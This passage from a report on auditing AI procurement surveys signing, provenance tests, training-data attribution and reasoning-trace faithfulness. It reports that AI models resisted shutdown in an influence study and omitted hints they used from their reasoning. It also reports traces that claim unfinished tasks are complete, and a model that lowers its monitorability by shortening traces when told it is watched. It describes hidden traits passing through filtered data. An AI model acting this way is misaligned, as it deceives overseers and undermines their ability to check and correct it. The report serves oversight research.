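Open-weight models are not much better in this respect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds none that includes the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. These releases would therefore struggle to meet GSA's definition of a "Fully Open Model", which requires public datasets. But Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

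### Signing a model

Cryptographic signing protects a record against later changes. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, describes how it works for models:

1. The publisher's software runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one.
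2. The software lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher holds.
4. The buyer's software checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the files on the buyer's own disk and compares the results with the manifest.

The check succeeds only if

Verify(public key, manifest, signature) = true, and H(file *i*) = *h*ᵢ for every file *i*,

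where H is the hash function and *h*ᵢ is the hash in the manifest. The buyer then knows that the files have not changed since the holder of the private key signed them. What happened earlier is another matter. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication, and it recommends signing at both points.

A producer can also sign statements about a model, such as which dataset it was trained on or what test score it reached. The signature proves who made the statement, not that it is true. If a statement is false, CoSAI's remedy is for buyers to stop trusting the producer who signed it. CoSAI goes too far when it calls signing "a key element for AI explainability", because the assistant's refusal of the warehouse worker's claim would be no easier to explain if the integrator had signed every file.

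Suppliers have begun to adopt signing. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a common format that covers a model's weights, configuration files and datasets in one signature. Details of the training data's sources were planned for later versions. NVIDIA's and Google's model hubs have integrated the format, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025). But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that operators still have to enforce signature checks manually when they download a model to run it. When a supplier keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet, the buyer has no file to check.

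Even buyers who hold a model's files may be running a version its maker never signed. People often quantise a model, storing its weights with less precision, so that it can run on cheaper hardware. A third party usually does this, and the resulting file no longer matches the maker's signature. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could repeat the quantisation and get an identical file. They examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face and found none with complete enough records to allow this. The file format has no field for the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, which can affect rounding.

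This gap would be fairly easy to close. In four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing pieces of information and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly. An agency could require its integrator to record that information. But an exact match would prove only that the third party had quantised the model honestly. If somebody had tampered with the original weights, the files would still match, because both would be made from those weights.

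### Testing whether one model descends from another

Bills of materials and signatures concern records and files, so checking them doesn't require examining the model's behaviour. Lineage tests and membership inference analyse the model through its outputs. Proof-of-training-data protocols mainly check records by repeating parts of the training, though they can also include a test of the model.

A lineage test could be useful if a supplier claimed to have trained its model from scratch in the United States and the agency suspected that it had fine-tuned a foreign open-weight model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for such cases that needs no access to weights or training data. The tester sends *T* short random prompts to the suspected child *g* and the suspected parent *f*, avoiding prompts with an obvious continuation,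 and measures how often the two models agree on the next token:

μ(*f*, *g*) = (number of prompts on which *f* and *g* give the same next token) / *T*

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester measures how often *g* agrees with several control models. If *g* agrees with *f* significantly more often than with any of the controls, the tester concludes that *g* descends from *f*.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models. Between 5% and 10% of the positive results were wrong, and the test missed between 10% and 20% of the true descendants. That is accurate enough to justify questioning the supplier, but not cancelling a contract. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than many commercial ones, and the tester has to guess the parent in advance. More seriously, the evaluation assumed that the supplier wasn't trying to evade the test. A supplier that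 lies about its model's origin has a strong reason to disguise it, for instance by adding noise to the outputs, and they left that problem to later work.

The parent model's developer can run a test with firmer statistics. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the fact that examples from late in training leave stronger traces than earlier ones. The developer has a private record of the random order in which the parent was trained on its data. If the suspect model assigns systematically higher probability to the later examples, the developer can calculate how unlikely that pattern would be by chance. An agency could not run the test alone because it lacks this record.

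### Proof of training data

Neither lineage test can establish whether a supplier's list of training data is complete. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a more ambitious check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The supplier commits in advance to its random seed for training and saves copies of the weights during training. It then gives a verifier the data, the code and the saved weights. The verifier repeats a few stretches of the training and checks whether the results match the saved copies. The verifier can also test the saved copies directly, because a model predicts a batch of text unusually well shortly after training on it. If a saved copy shows no such effect for the declared batch, the supplier probably trained on different data.

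In their experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from research on similar protocols. But the verifier repeats only part of the training, so a supplier might be able to add a small amount of undeclared data undetected. Training also rarely gives exactly the same numbers on different machines, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies. Access is a practical obstacle because the verifier needs the training data and the weights, which most companies guard closely. An agency would probably have to rely on a third party that the supplier trusted.

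Another approach uses secure hardware to record proof of how a model is trained as the training happens. Erfan and colleagues mention AICert, which ties the training settings and dataset hashes to a proof from the hardware. However, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current methods lack an efficient way to bind evidence about training data to the resulting model. Both approaches also require preparations before training, so an agency buying a finished model is too late to request them.

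### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing whether a particular text was in a model's training set. The agency might want to know, for example, whether the integrator had passed its case files to the supplier. Most methods rely on models finding familiar text less surprising. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, the average surprise is

L(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

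and the simplest method concludes that the model trained on *x* if L(*x*) falls below some threshold. The tester needs the probabilities that the model assigns to the text, which many commercial services don't reveal, but doesn't need the weights.

Methods for testing whether a text was in a model's training data work badly on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tried several on models with up to 12 billion parameters. The training data was public, so they could check every guess, and in most settings the methods barely beat chance. They also found that in some apparent successes, the texts from outside the training set were newer than those inside it, so a method could score well just by telling old text from new. Hayes and colleagues (2025) used far more computing power on a stronger method. In practical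 settings, it still ranked a text from the training set above one from outside it less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that a positive result from such an attack is good evidence only if the attack rarely flags texts the model never saw. Measuring how often it does so would require training the same model again without the disputed text, which is far too expensive. A better attack alone would therefore not turn a positive result into proof.

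They make an exception for random strings planted in the data beforehand. Before handing over its files, the agency could generate 1,000 random strings, choose one at random and hide it in them. If the supplier's model later assigned that string the highest probability of the 1,000, the odds of this happening by chance would be 1 in 1,000. This is the most useful form of membership inference for a buyer, and it takes little effort. However, it works only for data that the buyer controls, and a negative result doesn't show that the supplier left the files out of training. The supplier might have removed the string while cleaning the data, or the model might have trained on it without memorising it.

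### Subliminal learning

Even if a supplier kept a complete, accurate and signed register of its training data and opened it to inspection, an auditor could read every entry and still miss something important that the model had learned from the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told one language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then filtered out every answer that contained anything other than numbers or had the wrong format. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that this removed between 23% and 38% of the data in the number experiments. They trained a student, a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

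The effect extended beyond harmless preferences. In another experiment, training on insecure code had made the teacher's behavior broadly malicious. Students trained on its number lists gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none. The filter had also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

The main criticism is that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the student having the same standing instructions in the test as in training. When both used the default instructions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model,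 the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When both used instructions that called the model ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%. When the student trained with either set of instructions but had none in the test, the share never rose much above 13%.

Even so, the fragility gives a buyer little reassurance. Integrators often use LoRA because it takes little compute, and an integrator might well keep the same standing instructions in training and in service.

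Removing suspicious parts of the data is only a partial defence, because a trait can move elsewhere, as Kim and Choi (2026) found in *A balloon effect*. They compared models that had been given a trait with neutral ones, banned the character that the trait made most over-represented, and let the models write again. In 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, another character then became over-represented. When they banned all digits, a teacher that loved snails wrote "Snail" over and over. When they banned the word, it wrote fragments of it. Their widest ban on characters cut the measured transfer to a quarter but left most of the difference between two teachers' character frequencies in place, so visible traces in the data are also a poor guide to how much a student will learn.

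*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) identifies another way a review could fail. A filter rejected much of a biased teacher's work but almost none of an unbiased teacher's, so the surviving examples covered a different mix of tasks. If that mix passes on the trait, an auditor could approve every example individually and still miss it. Even an auditor who knew the teacher's trait might test the student for the wrong one. In experiments with favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picked up the teacher's preference less strongly than a different one.

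Suppose the integrator had asked another language model to write several thousand practice claims for training the disability assistant. If that model tended to favour refusal, the assistant might have picked up the tendency even though the claims looked ordinary. Nobody has shown this for benefit decisions, and most of the experiments used simple traits such as favourite animals. Still, the agency has good reason to ask which model wrote any synthetic data and whether it shares a base model with the product. Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different base models mostly failed, although *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites later work in which ordinary prose carried a trait across. An auditor who knew which model wrote the practice claims would know to test the assistant for a bias towards refusal. If the test found one, the integrator would still have to retrain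 the assistant without the claims, or estimate their effect with a method such as influence functions, to establish that they had caused it.

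## Can an output be traced to the training data behind it?

Researchers can estimate quite accurately how an output would have changed if an integrator had left out some of the data it used to adjust a model. Estimates are much less certain for data used in pretraining, the supplier's first and largest round of training on general text. If the supplier's data is open, software can quickly find passages in it that match an output word for word, but a match doesn't show that the passage caused the output.

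If the auditor suspects that the synthetic practice claims caused the output, the integrator can retrain the assistant once without them. If the auditor has no particular suspicion, the integrator would need to retrain it several thousand times, leaving out a different example each time. Influence functions estimate the results without the retraining.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the method from statistics. Training looks for the weights *θ* that give the lowest average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, over *n* examples. Koh and Liang worked out what happens if one example *z* counts for slightly more, by an amount *ε*:

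minimise (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*) + *ε* *L*(*z*, *θ*)

1. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) lists how fast the loss on *z* changes as each weight changes. The extra emphasis on *z* pushes the weights in the opposite direction, which lowers that loss.
2. The other examples hold the weights in place. The Hessian *H*, a matrix of second derivatives, measures how strongly, by how steeply the average loss rises as the weights move. Multiplying the push by the inverse of *H* gives the change in the weights, −*ε* *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*).
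3. Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss at a test point gives the change in the loss there.

Per unit of *ε*, the result is

influence of *z* on the test loss = −∇*L*(test, *θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

or, in words, minus the test gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the gradient at *z*. Each example has a share of 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* corresponds to *ε* = −1/*n*.

A model with a single weight shows how this works. It always predicts the same number *θ*, its training data are 2, 4 and 9, and its loss is half the squared error, ½(*θ* − *z*)². The mean gives the lowest average loss, so the model predicts 5. The gradient at 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the Hessian is 1, so extra emphasis on the 9 raises the prediction at a rate of 4 per unit of *ε*. Removing the 9 corresponds to *ε* = −1/3, which gives an estimated change of 4 × (−1/3) = −1.33. The actual change is −2,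 because the model retrained without the 9 predicts 3, the mean of 2 and 4.

For a test value of 3, the test gradient is 5 − 3 = 2, so the influence is −2 × 1 × (−4) = 8. The predicted change in test loss from removing the 9 is therefore 8 × (−1/3) ≈ −2.67. The actual change is −2, because the loss falls from 2 to 0.

| Effect of removing the 9 | Influence estimate | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
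| On the prediction | −1.33 | −2 |
| On the loss at a test value of 3 | −2.67 | −2 |

The estimates have the right sign but the wrong size, because the formula is exact only for a tiny change in emphasis, and removing one of three examples is a large change. The formula keeps *H* fixed, although a third of it came from the removed example, so it understates the shift. It also treats the loss as a straight line with the slope it has at 5, although the real slope shrinks to zero as the prediction moves to 3. The estimate therefore implies a final loss of −0.67, which is impossible for a squared error. With 3,000 examples instead of three, the estimated shift from removing one would be almost exact. Koh and Liang found that estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple model that classified handwritten digits.

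### Why neural networks are harder

The match is often poor in neural networks, but the straight-line errors in the small example are not the main reason. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the discrepancy into five parts and found that, in most networks, the straight-line errors were at most a tenth the size of the rest.

Three other differences mattered more. First, a set of numbers has one mean, but many settings of a network's weights can fit the same data about equally well. Retraining from scratch may end at a distant setting, while the formula describes a small step from the current one. Second, engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from the extra training and not from the missing example. Third, a network's Hessian often has no usable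 inverse. Researchers fix this by adding a small number to each diagonal entry, which in effect penalises large moves away from the current weights.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give good estimates of how a model would change if it fitted one example less closely while keeping its other predictions roughly the same. These estimates can help an auditor find mislabelled files among the past decisions, but they do not reliably predict what a retrained assistant would have recommended.

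### Scaling up to language models

A model with 52 billion weights has a Hessian with more than 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. In the Anthropic study *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with much smaller matrices. This made influence estimates possible for models with up to 52 billion weights.

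The remaining expense was computing the gradient of every training example. Doing this for a single output would have cost as much as pretraining the model, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars. They either narrowed the search to 10,000 passages that shared words with the output, or scanned at least ten million passages for many outputs at once. Both approaches could have missed more influential text.

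One of the outputs was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the output but had little to do with its subject. In the largest model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Influence was also spread across many passages. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the output. There may therefore be no single document that an auditor could identify as responsible for the refusal.

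These results are suggestive, but Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the alternative quantity that Bae and colleagues proposed, not against retraining. They also studied pretrained models, so their estimates do not explain why a finished assistant gave one answer instead of another.

*TRAK* (2023) reduces computation in a different way, by using random projection to compress each example's gradient into a short list of numbers. Researchers usually average the scores over several trained models. A later analysis, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), found that the method's straight-line approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Too much compression can remove that distinction. The formal results cover only models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes the disability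 assistant.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

The standard check for an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove a random portion of the training data, often 1%, retrain the model and measure its loss on a test case. They repeat this with many different portions, then calculate the rank correlation between the measured losses and those the method predicted. A score of 1 means the method ranked the losses perfectly, and 0 means its predictions were uncorrelated with them.

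In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) introduced the method with the best scores. Training is a long series of small updates to the weights, each based on a few examples. MAGIC starts from the finished model's output and works backwards through every update, adding up how much each example contributed. This gives the exact influence function for the whole training run, instead of an approximation based on the final weights. On a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96, while older methods reached about 0.25. On a LoRA fine-tune of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it scored 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing.

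MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every output, and each costs three to five times as much as the training itself. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share passes among many outputs. Their method, SPELL, was better than other ways of saving passes but lost much of the accuracy:

| Model, with 1% of the data removed | Method | Score | Backward passes |
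|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | MAGIC | 0.96 | One per output |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | MAGIC | 0.97 | One per output |
| Language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned | MAGIC | 0.995 | 500 for 500 outputs |
| The same | SPELL | 0.55 | 100 for 500 outputs |
| The same | SPELL | 0.39 | 50 for 500 outputs |

The exact method is practical for the auditor here. The refusal is a single output and the integrator's data consists of only several thousand past decisions, so the method would take about as much compute as fine-tuning the assistant three to five more times.

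MAGIC has two limitations. It works only if small changes in the weight given to training examples have smooth effects, and in ordinary training they often don't. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps first can solve this problem, but the method then can't account for the data used in those steps. MAGIC is also a linear estimate, so it becomes less accurate as more data is removed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, its score on the image classifier was 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%. An auditor might want to know the effect of every refusal from one office, which could be a much larger share of the data and would not be a random sample. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the real effects of filtering or reweighting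 data.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran another test in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, checking whether methods can find the documents that taught a model a particular fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when a single document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 documents taught the same fact in different words. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula from search engines, did well throughout because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

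This matters for the agency because benefit decisions are repetitive. Hundreds of past refusals may apply the same rule to similar injuries, and keyword search may not help much when granted and refused claims use the same words.

Yu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. The usual methods average over a whole document, although the evidence may be in only a few tokens. The usual measure of loss also plays down tokens that the model has learned well. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the right token, then

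gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds

so the score of a token that the model predicts almost with certainty is close to zero, even if that token states the fact. When they used the log-odds instead and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, six methods found between 35 and 72 percentage points more of the right documents on average. The main comparison took about 2,400 hours of computing on graphics processors.

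The correction also improved results when Yu and colleagues ran a retraining test on an older benchmark. After they removed the documents that corrected TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy on the facts fell by 40%, compared with 8% for uncorrected TRAK. For EK-FAC, the correction increased the drop from 30% to 46%. These are large improvements, but they tested only one-token answers and still advise caution in high-stakes uses.

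There is less evidence on pretraining data, because each check requires pretraining a model again. *GRASP* (2026), a method for tracing outputs to pretraining data, limited its retraining tests to a model with 50 million weights and a pool of 10 billion tokens, citing the cost of retraining.

### Differences between training runs

Even two runs on identical data produce different models, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared this random variation with the variation that came from changing the data. The ratio, *λ*, was 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks and 3.43 for an image classifier. In the classifier, chance therefore contributed more than three times as much variance as the choice of data. If researchers average *R* retraining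 runs for each portion of data, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + *λ*/*R*)

With one run each, even a perfect method would score only 0.48 on the image classifier and 0.85 on the language task with the higher ratio. Some low scores in the literature are therefore partly due to the test. Vary and colleagues show how to correct for this, and their correction cut the number of retraining runs needed to reproduce a standard five-run score by a factor of two to five.

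Chance also affects what an auditor can claim. *f-INE* (2025) reports that existing methods give inconsistent influence scores from one run to another, so an example ranked near the top in one run may rank much lower in the next. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods should predict how the data affects the whole range of models that training might produce. Some examples change how much the outcome varies without changing its average.

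MAGIC avoids the problem by fixing every random choice, so its estimates concern one particular model. The auditor wants this because only one assistant was in service in March. But the integrator can fix those choices only if it has kept the random seed, the order of the examples and the exact training code. Otherwise, the auditor can establish only what training on those past decisions tends to produce. A single retrained assistant that grants the claim would be weak evidence, because another assistant trained on the original data might have granted it too.

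### Finding matching text with OLMoTrace

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach, searching a model's complete training data for passages that appear word for word in its output. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all their training data. The largest of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

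The search is fast because most of the work happens in advance. Software sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so all the places where a phrase occurs end up next to each other. To find a phrase, the software repeatedly halves the sorted list, which takes only about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens. When a user asks for a trace, OLMoTrace:

1. finds the longest match starting at each position in the output, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one;
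2. keeps the matches with the longest and rarest wording, about one for every 20 tokens of output;
3. retrieves up to ten documents for each match;
4. merges overlapping matches and repeated documents;
5. ranks the documents with BM25 by their relevance to the user's prompt and the output.

The first three steps averaged 4.46 seconds for outputs of about 458 tokens. The machine needed 40 terabytes of fast storage but no graphics processors.

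A match proves that the words were in the training data, which membership inference usually can't do. It doesn't prove that they affected the output, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output or as evidence supporting it. If the assistant wrote "the medical evidence does not support the claim", thousands of documents might contain that phrase, and removing any one of them from the training data would probably not change the output. The assistant might also have copied the words from the rulebook in its context.

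The absence of a match also proves little. The most influential passages for Anthropic's largest model had few words in common with the output, and in the experiments on subliminal learning, a model picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers. Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method on those longer than 15, because each new name broke up the match.

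### What the auditor could write

The methods support different statements about the refused claim, and they require different materials. The figures here are invented:

| Method | What the auditor could write | What someone must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Text search, as in OLMoTrace | "The main sentence of the recommendation appears word for word in 14 past decisions." | The full text of the training data |
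| Approximate influence, as in EK-FAC or TRAK | "These 50 past decisions are the best candidates for closer inspection." | The training data and the model's weights |
| Exact influence, as in MAGIC | "Without these 40 past decisions, this assistant's probability of refusal would have been about 55% instead of 70%." | The same, plus the training code, random seed and order of the examples |
| Retraining | "Nine of ten assistants trained without the practice claims granted the claim. Only two of ten trained with them did." | The training data, the training code and the original base model |

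Retraining gives the most convincing evidence when the auditor already suspects a particular set of examples, and it is probably practical for the integrator with only a few thousand past decisions. The influence methods are more useful for finding suspicious examples in the first place. A sensible order would be to search with a corrected version of EK-FAC or TRAK, read the files it ranks highest, and then retrain without any group that looks wrong.

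The agency and the integrator already hold the past decisions and the practice claims. They may not hold the weights, because some suppliers let customers fine-tune a model only on the supplier's own servers. In that case, the integrator could still retrain the model through the supplier's service, but only the supplier could compute influence. The auditor would also depend on the supplier for any check of the pretraining data. The supplier could run a text search like OLMoTrace on its private data and share only the results, but the auditor would have to trust that the search covered all the data.

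The integrator also has an interest in the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even if other methods contradict it. An integrator could try several methods and report only the one that points to the agency's own past decisions instead of its practice claims. The agency can make this harder by having the auditor choose the method, the output to measure and the number of retraining runs before anyone sees a result.

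## Does a summary of a model's reasoning steps show how it reached an answer?

An auditor can learn roughly what a model wrote while working out an answer from a summary of its reasoning, but that text may omit whatever decided the answer. In 2026 tests, models often failed to mention an influence that researchers had deliberately introduced. Records of the documents a system retrieved and the actions it took are more reliable, because ordinary software can create them without relying on the model's account of what it did.

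The March 2026 draft of the federal AI clause did not make this difference clear. GSA asked for "summarized intermediate processing actions and decision points", so an integrator could have offered an event log, the model's reasoning trace or a summary of that trace.

### How software and models produce these records

The event log comes from the integrator's software. When the disability assistant needs a rule, the model writes a search request in a fixed format. The software runs the search and adds the results to the context, which is all the text the model can use to predict the next token. Since every request passes through the software, the log can include the request, the time and the passages returned. It may still be too sparse, for instance if it records only the title of a rulebook page that has since been rewritten.

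An integrator could also ask the model to list its own steps. The list would look like a log, but the model would generate it like any other output, and it might be wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed et al., 2026) gives examples of how such accounts fail, including a system that marks a task complete without solving it and a medical report with fabricated citations.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes as working before its final answer. The trace becomes part of the model's context, so it can affect the answer. But the model need not put all of its internal computation into words. Suppliers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, which favours traces that help the model answer correctly. It remains unclear whether this training also makes traces more faithful to the model's internal computation, according to *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*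 (2026).

Buyers of the leading commercial models rarely see the full reasoning trace. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs return only a summary, typically written by a cheaper and less capable model, and that the hidden traces of Claude models are about five times as long as the summaries.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summarising can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction. Summarising can also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add claims the trace did not support. The explanation on the caseworker's screen may reflect the computation even less accurately, because a supplier may tune it for clarity or persuasion.

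Suppose the trace for the refused claim included a statement that the medical report was too old, then a suggestion that the time limit might apply only to renewals, and ended in a refusal without resolving that point. A summary might read, "Checked the medical report against the time limit." That would be true, but the auditor would not learn that the trace left open whether the time limit applied.

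### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know what decided a model's answer, which makes it hard to tell whether a trace is faithful. The standard experiment gets around this by adding an influence on purpose:

1. The researchers give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again, but add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
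3. If the model switches to D, they count the hint as having influenced the answer.
4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers ran the best-known test of whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint it used to reach its answer. The hint appeared in the reasoning 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The rate was less than 2% for models that had learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score. Suppliers have since replaced both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

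*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its acknowledgement rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. That rise doesn't show that models have become more honest since 2025. Young attributes it to more explicit hints, a judge that accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and possibly an update to the model by the hosting service.

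The way researchers judge the traces also makes a large difference. In Young's main measurement, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each trace and decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and accepted any trace that contained them. It passed the remaining traces to a panel of three other models. The two methods gave these rates for the same answers:

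| What the hint cited | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion probably arises because some traces mention the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer. The choice of method also changes which supplier looks best. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.9% under the word search and panel, ranking first of the 12 models, but 68.3% under Claude Sonnet 4, ranking seventh. A buyer who asks for a "faithfulness score" should therefore specify the hints and the judge.

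By the stricter measure, acknowledgments in the traces were rarest for the two kinds of hint that most resemble material in a claim file. A file might contain a company doctor's opinion, or a note that the agency refused the same worker last year. If either influenced the assistant's answer, the trace might list other reasons instead.

The final answers, which are what users see, mentioned the hint less often than the reasoning traces did. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of traces mentioned it, but only about 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the final answer to a multiple-choice question is short and the prompt didn't ask for a list of influences. Either way, someone who read only the final answer would usually not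 have learned about the hint. The paragraph that the disability assistant writes for the caseworker is also a final answer.

A supplier's summary draws on the trace, so it might mention the hint more often than the final answer does. Neither Young nor Li and colleagues tested summaries, the form of reasoning text that GSA asked for. Li and colleagues had access to traces and activations, but left to future work how much information is lost between the trace, the summary and the explanation shown to users.

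Hint experiments are also limited to detecting influences the researchers thought to plant, whichever judge is used. A model could acknowledge every hint about professors and still fail to mention that a claimant's postcode influenced its answer.

### Long reasoning and newer models

A trace is likely to be more informative when the model needs it to work out the answer. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it often has to write down intermediate results and use them later. If a claim depends on 14 months of pay from three employers, the model will probably write out subtotals, which an auditor can check. If the claim resembles hundreds of refused claims, the model may settle on refusal almost immediately and then write out plausible reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* cites research that found models sometimes settled on an answer before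 the trace revealed it, especially on easier tasks.

However, an auditor can't judge a trace's faithfulness by its length, because Young found no consistent relationship between the two. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens, but ranked tenth of the 12 models for faithfulness. GPT-OSS-120B ranked second with a median of 951 tokens.

Suppliers have a financial reason to shorten traces, since every token uses computing time. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained to reason more briefly. It measured faithfulness differently, by whether a trace predicted the model's answers to related questions. Most of the training methods made the traces less faithful, although some cut their length by 40% to 65% without doing so. The shorter traces were still about as likely to reveal that a planted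 influence had affected the answer. Where that likelihood fell, the drop depended on how much shorter the traces were than the original model's, not on their absolute length. An auditor who sees only the finished product can't compare its traces with the original model's.

A behaviour is called monitorable if a person or program reading the model's text can detect it more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common verdict. A reasoning trace can make a behaviour monitorable without being a complete account of the model's computation.

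The most recent evidence from a leading commercial model is discouraging. In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decline was significant at most output lengths, so longer outputs did not generally solve the problem. OpenAI also found that Astra could better control what it wrote in its trace. Gizmodo reported from the system card that, in one evaluation, telling the model that a monitor was present could make it shorten its trace disproportionately. If an integrator's standing instructions tell the assistant that auditors will review its reasoning, the assistant might therefore write a shorter trace.

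### Would unsummarised traces be better?

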